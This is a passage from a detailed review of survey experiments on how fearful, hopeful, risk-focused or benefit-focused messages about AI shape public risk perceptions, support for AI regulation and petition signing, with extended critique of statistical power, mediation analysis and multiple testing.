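Roniger wrote all three articles herself so that they would be comparable. Each explains that AI seems to be advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either because malicious people use them to do harm or because they escape human control. The fear article covers only these dangers. The hope article is more optimistic and describes promising efforts to reduce them. The mixed article begins with the dangers and ends with the efforts, in line with Nabi's idea of emotional flow.

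The articles therefore differ in content as well as emotion. Readers of the hope article, unlike readers of the fear article, learned that someone was working on the problem, which is information about efficacy. Under the extended parallel process model, the fear article should have been the least persuasive of the three because it presents a threat without a remedy.

After reading, participants reported which emotions they had felt. Roniger used their answers as a manipulation check and to try to separate the effect of emotion from other differences between the articles. Participants then rated the level of existential risk and of large-scale risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), and estimated how likely each was within five and ten years. They also said whether they would support a federal agency that regulated AI much as the Food and Drug Administration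 regulates medicines, and whether they would support a six-month pause in some AI development, which an open letter had called for that March. Finally, they said how likely they were to look for more information about the risks, and to start a conversation about them, in the next six months.

### Results by outcome

The fear article raised perceived risk most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. The groups differed significantly on every measure of existential risk. Much of the change was at the ends of the scale. Among readers of the fear article, 9% rated existential risk at 7, compared with 2% of the control group (roughly 27 people against 6), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The share who chose 1 was a third of that in the control group. Roniger's mediation analysis attributed the increase mainly to fear. Readers also found the fear article less credible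 than the others, which limited the increase.

All three articles significantly raised support for a federal regulator compared with the control group. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. The hope article seems to have raised support because its readers thought regulation would be more effective and found the article more credible, not because it made them feel hopeful. People who reported more fear were more likely to support the regulator.

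The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a pause, even though Roniger gave participants a short overview of different opinions about a pause before asking for theirs. That overview makes this result a little closer to real politics than the others. Fear was associated with more support for a pause, and hope with less. Perhaps readers who learned that efforts to control AI were going well saw less reason to stop. Women and older people were also more likely to support a pause.

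Readers of the fear article and the hope article both reported slightly stronger intentions than the control group to look for information and talk about the risks. Participants who felt more fear or hope also reported stronger intentions. Roniger did not check whether anyone later acted on these intentions.

### Did hope work best for regulation?

The experiment showed that each article did better than no article, but it did not show that any article did better than another. An automatically generated summary of the study goes further than this, saying that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation." Roniger also went further than her own test when she wrote of the hope article's "overall stronger effect".

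If all three articles were equally persuasive, one would still have scored highest, because each group contains different people. The hope article may be better, or it may be slightly worse than the fear article and have happened to get more receptive readers. The mediation results don't justify the summary either, because they link support for regulation to fear, credibility and belief that regulation would work. On Roniger's analysis, the lesson for a campaigner would be to explain how a regulator could succeed, which a frightening article can also do.

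### What 300 people per group can detect

Roniger's experiment was large enough to show that the articles had an effect but probably too small to rank them. The observed difference between two groups of n people typically differs from the true difference by about √(1/n + 1/n) = √(2/n) standard deviations because of chance. This typical error is called the standard error, and with 300 people in each group it is about 0.08 standard deviations.

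By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means about 0.16 standard deviations. If the true difference were exactly 0.16, the experiment would miss it half the time, since the observed difference would be as likely to fall below that threshold as above it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect is therefore 2.8 × √(2/300), or about 0.23 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, that is about 11 percentage points.

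| True difference between two articles, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 300 readers each | Readers per article needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9% | 6,300 |
| 0.10 | 23% | 1,600 |
| 0.20 | 69% | 400 |
| 0.30 | 96% | 175 |

A five-point difference in support between two articles would matter to a campaigner, but it is about 0.10 standard deviations, and an experiment of this size would miss it about three times in four. Differences this small are likely here, because two competent articles on the same danger should differ by less than the 0.29 standard deviations that health researchers found for the average fear appeal.

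A recent experiment shows how imprecise estimates from groups of this size are. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built software that helps people write a story about their own life under a possible future, with an AI suggesting the next words. In their first study, 333 people wrote about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to science funding, and 331 read an expert's story on the same issue. The writers supported science funding more than the readers did, by 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.32. That margin of 0.16 either way matches the formula. If the hope article had beaten the fear article by 0.08 standard deviations, the same margin would give an interval from 0.08 in favour of fear to 0.24 in favour of hope.

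### One article per emotion

The experiment also used only one article for each emotion, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. Any two articles differ in their examples, clarity and sources, and in how much readers trust them. Roniger accepted that her articles must have differed in ways other than emotion, which was one reason she asked people what they had felt. The fear article's low credibility, for example, could be typical of frightening articles or specific to the one she wrote.

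Suppose fearful and hopeful articles are equally persuasive on average, but articles of each kind vary in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of 0.10. A researcher who picks one of each will typically find a gap of about 0.14 (0.10 × √2) between them, purely because of which two they picked. Testing the articles on a million readers would measure that gap very precisely but wouldn't show that emotion caused it. With ten articles per emotion, the typical gap between the two averages would shrink to about 0.04.

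In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it significantly more than stories that gave statistics. Readers also rated the stories about individual victims as more vivid. Two writers trying to frighten people about AI could easily differ on whether to include a victim, and their articles would then have different effects.

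Using more texts with the same number of participants leaves fewer people per text, which makes individual texts harder to compare. In *The hype effect*, 622 Americans each watched one of ten news videos about self-driving cars or AI in finance, which varied in how exaggerated they were and whether the outcome was good or bad. With about 62 people per video, the experiment could detect a difference between two particular videos only if it was at least about half a standard deviation. Researchers can recover most of the lost precision by pooling, for example by comparing all the videos with bad outcomes to all those with good ones. The study measured anxiety and the credibility of scientists and journalists, not support for regulation, but an experiment on fear and hope could use the same design.

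### What the mediation analysis can and cannot show

Roniger's explanation of why the hope article did well depends on mediation analysis. This method usually multiplies how much an article changes a feeling or belief by how much support rises with that feeling or belief among people who read the same thing.

In an invented case that would fit her results on the regulator, the fear article raises fear by 0.6 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of fear goes with 0.3 more support, so fear contributes 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The hope article raises fear by only 0.2, which contributes 0.06, but it also raises the belief that regulation would work by 0.4. Each standard deviation of that belief goes with 0.4 more support, which adds 0.16, for a total of 0.22. The two articles work in different ways, but their effects differ by only 0.04, a gap that would take nearly 10,000 readers per article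 to detect.

Only the first number in each product comes from random assignment. The second is a correlation, which is unusually hard to interpret for regulation. Someone who already wants a federal agency for AI will probably say that regulation would be effective and find an article about controlling AI credible. In that case, their support explains both answers. Perceived efficacy and support for regulation are such similar judgements that a strong correlation between them is little evidence of what would happen if a campaigner raised one of them.

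The science funding study shows how misleading mediation analysis can be. Ashkinaze and colleagues had two comparison groups. One read an expert's story, and the other used the same software as the main group to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Compared with this second group, people who wrote about delayed medical care felt the issue was much closer to their own lives, by 0.80 standard deviations. The mediation analysis estimated that this closeness had raised support for science funding by 0.33. But support had risen by only 0.10 in total, which was not statistically significant. For both figures to be right, the writing exercise must also have reduced support by 0.23 in some other way. A simpler explanation is that people who already cared about science funding also felt closer to it, which would inflate the 0.33.

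Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomise closeness, so their estimates do not identify a causal path. Their sensitivity analysis found that an unmeasured influence could fully explain the result only if it created a correlation of about 0.40 between the parts of closeness and support that their model left unexplained. A long-standing interest in science could account for much of that correlation. In their second study, on cyberattacks against satellites, the threshold was about 0.6 and total support did rise, by 0.67 compared with the unrelated writing task, so the evidence for the role of closeness is stronger there.

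A better test would randomise fear, as Algan and colleagues tried to do with their videos. Frightening viewers hardly changed their support for climate policies, whereas fear predicted support for a regulator in Roniger's data. The subjects and materials differ, so both results could be right, but her correlation could also arise because people who scare easily tend to favour strict rules anyway.

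Efficacy information would be easier to randomise. A researcher could give half the copies of the fear article and half the copies of the hope article the same extra paragraph explaining how drug approval has kept unsafe medicines off the market. Comparing readers' responses to copies with and without the paragraph would show the effect of efficacy information, and whether that effect is larger in the fear article than in the hope article.

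### Many outcomes, measured in 2023

Roniger asked about at least ten outcomes: six measures of risk, the regulator, the pause and two intentions. Four groups can be paired in six ways, so comparing every pair on ten outcomes would take 60 comparisons. If the articles had no effect, about three of those would still be significant at the 5% level. Chance is unlikely to explain the results on existential risk, where the measures agreed, although they overlap too much to be independent confirmations. It is more likely to explain the small effects on intentions.

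Roniger acknowledged that she had "tested too many things without robust hypotheses" and had struggled to choose a statistical method, and she wrote that readers should interpret the results with caution. It was her first study of this kind, and she had one summer to do it. The dissertation remains unpublished, but she shared the submitted version, including the full text of the articles, and offered her data to others. Someone could use the data to calculate confidence intervals for the differences between the articles without running a new survey.

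The study's date also limits its use to campaigners now. In 2023 the idea that AI might cause a catastrophe was new to many people, and an article could introduce it. By 2026 many readers already have a view, so a single article should change it less. Navigator Research found that support for regulation has grown, which also leaves less room for any article to raise it.

Party differences have also changed. Roniger observed that Republicans saw more risk from AI but supported regulating it less, and suggested studying how to win them over. The YouGov and Navigator polls from autumn 2026 suggest that Republicans now see less risk than others but mostly want more regulation. A fear article that failed to win over Republicans in 2023 because they were already worried might affect them differently now.

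### Later experiments

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of Roniger's study, or any other experiment in which participants read randomly assigned fearful or hopeful articles about AI and then answer questions about regulation. Two newer studies test parts of the question.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views. They edited the same passages into versions with and without such language and found little or no difference. To check that reading could change opinions within one session, they also gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of extracts from three published articles about severe risks from AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society more negatively and became less confident that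 testing can make AI systems safe.

The second change matters for Roniger's results because, if frightening articles make people doubt that safety measures work, they weaken the belief that seems to have helped her hope article. The evidence for it is strong by the Bayes factor Hou and colleagues used, as the data were about 37 times as likely if there had been a change as if there had been none. But they asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, and the Doomsday analysis compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. If the later questions were harder to answer positively, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The packet did not clearly change views about losing control of AI, which is surprising for a text about catastrophe. The study had no hopeful packet and did not ask about regulation.

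The other study, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, reports two experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists made people more supportive of AI research and more willing to raise awareness. The messages worked indirectly, by leading people to think that scientists agreed, which in turn improved their beliefs about AI and made them more hopeful. The researchers measured hope without randomising it, so the limits of mediation analysis apply here too.

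These people seem to have been hopeful about what AI can achieve, whereas Roniger's article offered hope that people can keep it under control. Someone with the first kind of hope may want more AI research and see little need for a regulator, while someone with the second may want a regulator because they expect it to work. A manipulation check that measures only how hopeful people feel would give both the same score.

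## Experiments on news of AI's risks and benefits

Unlike Roniger, most researchers who test messages about AI vary the content without trying to evoke a particular emotion. They give some people news of AI's dangers and others news of its benefits. They have found that one short text can change beliefs about AI a lot but changes support for regulation only a little.

### From one sentence to a whole article

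*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment conducted in March 2020, before the release of ChatGPT, with 1,936 American adults. All of them read a definition of AI. Some then read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both statements, and some neither. Bingaman and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to see pictures of an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, two personal robots, or the menacing machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or to see no picture.

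The researchers averaged answers to three questions, on developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI, into a score from 0 to 4, with higher numbers meaning more support for AI. The survey included no questions about regulation. People who read the optimistic sentence averaged 2.59 and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41, a statistically significant but small difference of 0.17 standard deviations. People who read neither sentence averaged 2.50, which was not significantly different from either of the other averages.

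The pictures had no significant effect by themselves and seemed to matter only when paired with a sentence that suited them. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the virtual assistants with the optimistic one. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. With 16 combinations of text and picture and about 120 people in each, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.3 even if no combination had any effect.

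Bingaman and colleagues suspected that a single sentence was too weak a treatment. In May 2024 another group of American researchers tested two mock news articles of just over 400 words each, one on AI's benefits and one on its risks. Both covered jobs, health care, public safety and education, among other subjects. People given the benefits article read, for instance, that AI could tailor teaching to each pupil. Those given the risks article read that pupils might never learn to write well and might spend more time with devices than with teachers. A control group read only a definition of AI.

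The risks article worsened people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefits article improved them by 0.40 points. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey paper that used the same five questions, shows that people's answers to them are very consistent with one another, so the score is close to a measure of their overall opinion of AI.

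The researchers then asked how important it was for the federal government to regulate the development of AI, also on a seven-point scale. The risks article raised the average by 0.21 points (p = 0.008), while the benefits article did not change the average significantly. The p-value and group sizes imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the risks article raised support for regulation by about 0.12 standard deviations.

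These estimates are less certain because the survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while the control group had no article to skip. The control group finished with 1,330 people, and the two article groups with 829 and 877. If the three groups started at the same size, more than a third of the people assigned to read an article were missing at the end. Those who stayed may have been more patient, or more interested in AI, than the control group. The published effects on two other questions, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and whether its development should continue, are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error in one of them.

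### Electricity and emissions

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, studied a narrower subject and asked about regulation specific to it. They analysed answers from 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. One group read nothing, and the other groups each read a single paragraph.

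The positive paragraph stated that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if governments also adopted efficiency policies and low-carbon power. The negative paragraph stated that putting AI into every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland. Each paragraph came in two versions, one crediting the figures to scientists and the other to a news report.

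Participants then rated statements on scales from −100 to 100. The table gives the control group's average rating and how much each kind of paragraph changed it, with the two sources combined.

| Question | Control average | Positive paragraph | Negative paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | 32.8 | +1.8 | −10.5 |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
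| Government subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | 6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation and negative ones raised it. The evidence for the rise is borderline, and the fall is not established. They had preregistered the direction of each effect, recording it publicly before collecting data, so they used a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value. The rise of 5.4 points after the negative paragraph is significant by that test (p = 0.027) but not by the usual two-sided test (p = 0.053). The fall of 4.2 points after the positive paragraph is not significant by either test (p = 0.069 and 0.138).

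The 9.7-point gap between the readers of the two paragraphs is far too big to be due to chance, so news about AI's energy use clearly affected what people wanted from regulators. It is uncertain how much of the gap came from the bad news and how much from the good, but the best estimate is that a little over half came from the bad news.

The published standard errors imply that answers about regulation had a standard deviation of about 50 points. The negative paragraph raised support by about 0.11 standard deviations, almost the same as the risks article of May 2024. If two thirds of people already answered yes to a yes-or-no question, an effect of this size would raise that share by about four percentage points. Detecting such an effect reliably takes about 1,300 people per group. Brodeur and colleagues planned for an effect of 0.20 standard deviations and had 426 people in the control group,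 so their borderline result is about what one would expect from a real but small effect.

In this experiment, support for regulation changed about a fifth as much as beliefs did, in both directions. The negative paragraph moved beliefs about the environment by 29 points and support for regulation by 5, and the positive one moved them by 21 and 4. In the May 2024 experiment, the ratio for the risks article was about a quarter. Part of the gap must be a ceiling effect, since support for regulation started high. But people also support or oppose regulation for other reasons, such as their views of government, which a paragraph about energy use does not address.

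Support for subsidies changed much more. The positive paragraph was about energy savings in buildings, and the subsidy was for heating and cooling buildings, so the text gave readers a reason to want that policy. The negative paragraph was about AI in general and shifted opinion on the subsidy less, with a fall of 6.3 points that is significant only if the analysis adjusts for participants' backgrounds. Good news may have slightly reduced demand for regulation here but did not in May 2024, and the same reasoning may explain the difference. Learning that AI cuts emissions gives people a direct reason to relax environmental rules for AI companies, whereas people who learn that AI improves diagnosis and teaching can be pleased and still want a regulator.

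Bad news also affected views beyond its subject more than good news did. After reading about electricity, people were 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity and said they would use chatbots less in future. Good news about buildings had no measurable effect on either answer. It did make people somewhat more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, an odd result that could be chance. Both kinds of paragraph left people feeling four or five points less informed about AI and the environment, on a scale from 0 to 100, perhaps because they had not realised how much there was to know.

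Brodeur and colleagues found that people had understood the paragraph. When asked what the text said about AI's effect on the environment, readers of the positive versions answered above +70 on average, and readers of the negative versions answered below −70. The researchers did not ask whether readers felt worried or hopeful. The experiment tested the effect of information, so it can't show whether a more emotional account of the same figures would have worked better.

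The researchers also had to change their rule for excluding participants. They had planned to drop anyone who could not name the study's two subjects, AI and the environment. But people in the control group, who had read nothing about the environment, often guessed AI and employment. Dropping them would have made the groups differ, so the researchers accepted that answer. They report that the original rule gives similar results overall, except that the fall in support for regulation after a positive news report becomes statistically significant. That finding is fragile, since its significance depends on whether 111 people stay in the sample.

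Campaigners raise job losses more often than electricity. In a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko, cited in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), presenting AI as a replacement for workers raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three video conditions and planned to measure their economic expectations, views on redistribution and support for AI-specific regulation.

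### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have long argued that warnings about existential risk do damage even when they are sincere. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature* wrote, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The editors wanted discussion of actual risks instead. Critics say that dramatic stories draw people's limited attention to extinction, so biased algorithms, faked videos and lost jobs seem less pressing. They expect politicians and funders to follow the public, which lets companies escape rules on the products they already sell. Some critics add that this suits the companies.

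Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second step in three experiments on Prolific, with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

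In each experiment, three groups saw five headlines with their opening lines, and a control group saw none. One group's headlines were all about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about harms AI causes now, and the third's were about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in answers would come from the headlines' content, not their style. This is an unusually direct attempt to vary content while holding tone steady, though headlines about extinction are frightening in any style.

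Participants rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. From the second experiment on, they also rated how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how great its impact would be. The researchers added these ratings because the capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" an outcome, which mixes likelihood with capability. In the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms well above existential risks on capability and likelihood, but about equal to them on impact.

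The next table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's answers, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they also report p-values adjusted upward for the number of tests. A result is convincing if its adjusted p-value is still below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
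|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
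| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

As one would expect, the headlines raised belief in existential risk, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that used it. If they distracted people from AI's immediate harms, the seven estimates for those harms should be negative, but six are positive. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, though this effect shrank in the third experiment and was not significant after the correction.

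The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment. Its adjusted p-value of 0.051 is too close to the 0.05 threshold to dismiss the result. The third experiment, with more people, found a small rise instead, and the two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce. Hoes and Gilardi do not explain the difference, but the samples and tasks were not the same. Half the people in the second experiment were British, and each person rated one immediate harm picked at random. In the third, each person rated them all.

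The third experiment is the better guide because it was larger and its participants rated every item. Judging from its p-values, the true change in the perceived impact of immediate harms is probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale. So if extinction headlines distract individual readers from these harms at all, the effect is small.

The editors of *Nature* could accept all of this and keep most of their argument. A reader can rate both extinction and biased hiring software 8 out of 10, because a high rating for one doesn't require a lower rating for the other. Space on a newspaper's front page and time in a legislature are limited, so more attention to one subject can mean less for another even when no reader's opinion has changed. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks, which does force a choice, but the published article gives no estimate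 of how the headlines changed the rankings. In a University of Zurich announcement of the study, Hoes concluded only that debate about long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The largest experiment on AI news provides little published evidence on regulation. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment answered questions about AI governance and their feelings towards AI, and the first included a petition for responsible AI development. The short article concentrates on distraction and does not report effects on any of these measures, but the data are public, so other researchers can estimate them. With about 750 people per group, assuming equal groups, the second experiment could reliably detect a change of about 0.15 standard deviations in support for governance. The other two experiments found changes of 0.11 and 0.12,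 so a null result in the second experiment would be weak evidence against an effect of that size.

### Trust in governments and companies

People's responses to this news ought to depend on how much they trust the government to regulate AI, and companies to manage it without regulation. The evidence on this is mostly correlational. Alarming stories might also change that trust, but there is little randomised evidence on whether they do.

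Bullock and colleagues provide the most detailed correlations, from a survey of 1,099 Americans between May and July 2023, but they ran no experiment. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average trust in governments as part of the system that produces AI was 3.1, and their trust in companies was 3.4. The survey also measured trust in AI systems themselves, such as chatbots and robots, and how harmful people thought AI might be. The two outcomes were support for slowing AI development, through public campaigns or regulation, and support for banning AI smarter than humans, the data centers that could train it, and sentient machines.

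They conclude that people who trust the government more are more in favour of regulation, and people who trust AI companies more are less in favour. The finding about companies is straightforward, but the one about government holds only under a particular comparison, as the table on support for a slowdown shows. The first column of figures gives the plain correlation. The second comes from a regression that compares people who are alike on the other kinds of trust and on characteristics such as age, sex and income. In the third, the people compared are also alike in how much risk they see in AI.

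| Kind of trust | Plain correlation | Other kinds of trust held equal | Perceived risk held equal too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, single question | −0.28 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Governments, with two questions on power to regulate | −0.05 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| AI companies | −0.41 | −0.27 | −0.14 |
| AI systems | −0.46 | −0.37 | −0.18 |

On the single question, people who trust governments are less supportive of slowing AI down. The sign changes in the regression because people who trust governments also tend to trust companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI systems (0.62), and both of those go with wanting less regulation. In the regression that uses the single question, the coefficients are 0.09 for trust in governments, −0.21 for companies and −0.38 for AI systems. Adding the direct and indirect parts gives 0.09 − (0.21 × 0.68) − (0.38 × 0.62) = −0.29, almost exactly the plain correlation.

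Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. Supporters of a slowdown are easiest to find among people who distrust governments, companies and AI alike, which fits the Fox News poll on AI's speed and faith in Washington. The regression describes a smaller group, people who trust the government but not the companies.

The figures in the second row are larger because that measure adds two questions, on whether governments have the power to regulate AI and whether they can enforce the rules. These measure response efficacy more than trust, since someone may think the government is capable of regulating AI and still not trust it. When Bullock and colleagues dropped the two questions, the measure's link with support for a slowdown fell from 0.23 to 0.09. As with Roniger's hope article, support for regulation seems to go with the belief that regulation would work.

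Perceived risk predicted support better than any kind of trust did. When Bullock and colleagues added it to their model, the model explained 46% of the variation in support for a slowdown, up from 28%, and trust in companies no longer predicted support for bans. These correlations don't show what causes support. People who want AI slowed down for other reasons may come to distrust the firms that build it. Respondents also answered every question in one sitting, in a survey that dwelt on AI's dangers. Bullock and colleagues call for experiments to untangle the causes.

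Few experiments study changes in trust, because researchers usually treat it as a trait people already have when they start the survey. Brodeur and colleagues asked participants about their trust in scientists, news media and social media before showing them a paragraph about AI, and used the answers only to adjust their estimates. Their methods section lists trust in the information and changes in trust toward AI as outcomes, but the results include neither. They also planned to test whether the paragraphs' effects depended on people's trust, but left that for later.

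Their experiment does test whether the source of a message matters, and they found almost no sign that it does. The control group rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and from news media at 47, yet the source made a significant difference to only one measured outcome, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. The negative paragraph raised support for regulation by 7.6 points when it cited a scientist and by 3.3 when it cited a news report, but the difference of 4.3 could easily be chance.

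This is weaker evidence against a source effect than it sounds. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the scientist's true advantage could be anywhere from −2 to 11 points, and 11 would be twice the average effect of the negative paragraph. The two sources were also nearly the same, since the news version reported the scientists' figures in almost the same words. Neither source had anything to gain, so a message from a company boasting about its own energy savings, or from a campaign group attacking them, would be a stronger test of whether people discount a message because of who sends it.

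A few randomised studies measure trust, but seldom the kind that matters for regulation. In the May 2024 experiment, the risks article made people less likely to think that science can overcome almost any problem and more likely to think that it creates new ones, by 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers called this trust in science, but the question measures optimism about what science achieves, and a pessimist could still trust scientists. The drop may still affect regulation indirectly, because AI safety rules would rely on experts to test the systems, and Hou and colleagues found that confidence in testing fell after people read their "Doomsday" text.

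A 2023 Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues tested citizens' trust in government AI projects. According to the summary in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), telling people in general terms that the government's AI was ethical had little effect on their trust or their support for the projects. Their existing trust in government and in AI, and their worries about privacy, predicted their answers better. This suggests that trust is hard to build with one reassuring text. One alarming text may still damage it, since bad news moved beliefs twice as far as good news in the May 2024 results.

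Other experiments study trust in AI itself. Nikolova and co-authors ran a randomised survey on trust in AI advancements in the US and found more mistrust among women than men, and among older, White and US-born people. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment on health advice from chatbots that compared a generic disclaimer with fuller warnings, some specific to health and some explaining how the errors arise. The researchers predicted that the fuller warnings would lower trust in the advice. Results like these can help in designing warning labels, but a person can stop trusting a chatbot's medical advice without changing their mind about the company behind it or about Congress.

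The best design so far for comparing sources comes from China. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains the results of an April 2026 experiment that varied both how visible AI's risks were and who provided the information. The six sources included governments, scientists, AI companies and AI itself. Participants reported their trust in AI and in science before and after, along with their fear of AI, so the data can show whether trust changed. But the experiment had only 635 participants across 12 combinations, or about 53 in each. Even with both levels of visibility combined, a comparison of two sources could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, several times larger than the effects on support for regulation in the American experiments.

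## Experiments that measure petitions and political action

Few researchers have tested whether messages about AI make people act. Roniger asked only about intentions, and Hoes and Gilardi included a petition but did not report its results in their article. In the largest experiment to offer people a real petition about AI, a pessimistic speech made more people want government intervention but did not make more of them willing to sign.

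### Three speeches about AI and jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 adults in the US, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. About 8,100 of them read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, and a control group of 3,304 read none. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote automation and AI and to protect workers.

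All three speeches began and ended with the same words, so the experiment varied content more than emotion. The researchers did not ask people how they felt just after reading.

Participants then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, gave two reasons, and ticked the policies they preferred from a list of nine. Next they could choose one of three petitions on Change.org, or decline. The petitions repeated the positions in the speeches, and anyone who chose one received a link to it on the last screen of the survey.

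The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points compared with the control group. Chance could easily explain the effects in parentheses.

| Answer | Control group | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers should intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Willing to sign any petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | (+0.8) |
| Willing to sign the optimistic petition | 12% | (−1.3) | −3.4 | (−0.9) |
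| Willing to sign the balanced petition | 16% | (+0.6) | (+1.3) | (+0.8) |
| Willing to sign the pessimistic petition | 17% | −2.3 | (−1.4) | (+0.9) |

The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by about 0.14 standard deviations. Bad news about AI raised support for regulation by similar amounts in the American experiments (0.11 and 0.12). The effect of the optimistic speech is less certain, because it is significant in the main analysis, which adjusts for people's backgrounds, but not in a simple comparison of the groups (p = 0.095).

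The researchers call their findings similar in all three countries, but the pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the US and 2.7 in Germany. The gap between Italy and Germany is larger than chance would usually produce.

The speeches' effects on support for intervention did not closely match their effects on support for particular policies. Readers of all three speeches were slightly more likely than the control group to tick options for constraining big technology companies, either through stronger rules on AI and social media or by breaking up the largest firms. Among people who passed an attention check, the increase was 2.4 points after the optimistic speech, 2.5 after the pessimistic one and 4.8 after the balanced one. A speech praising AI is unlikely to have persuaded people to restrain AI companies, so perhaps reading any speech on the subject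 led people to tick more boxes. However, readers of the pessimistic speech supported a tax on robots more than readers of the optimistic one did.

### Which speeches made people less willing to sign

Battiston and colleagues found that willingness to sign a petition fell after the optimistic speech (p = 0.017) and the balanced speech (p = 0.005), but not after the pessimistic one. They write in their abstract that politicizing AI "reduces engagement in political mobilization", but in their introduction they more exactly attribute the drop to a "non-pessimistic narrative".

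The estimated effect of the pessimistic speech is 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.3, so the true effect could range from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 3.3. A campaigner who warns about lost jobs therefore has no reason to expect fewer signatures, but little reason to expect many more. Even for the petition that made the same argument, the speech raised willingness to sign by less than a point.

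Most of the drop came from the US, where the optimistic and balanced speeches each lowered willingness to sign by 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy, the estimates were between 1.4 and 3.0 points, and none was statistically significant. The differences between countries could be due to chance, so these results do not show that such speeches discourage only Americans.

### Explanations for the drop

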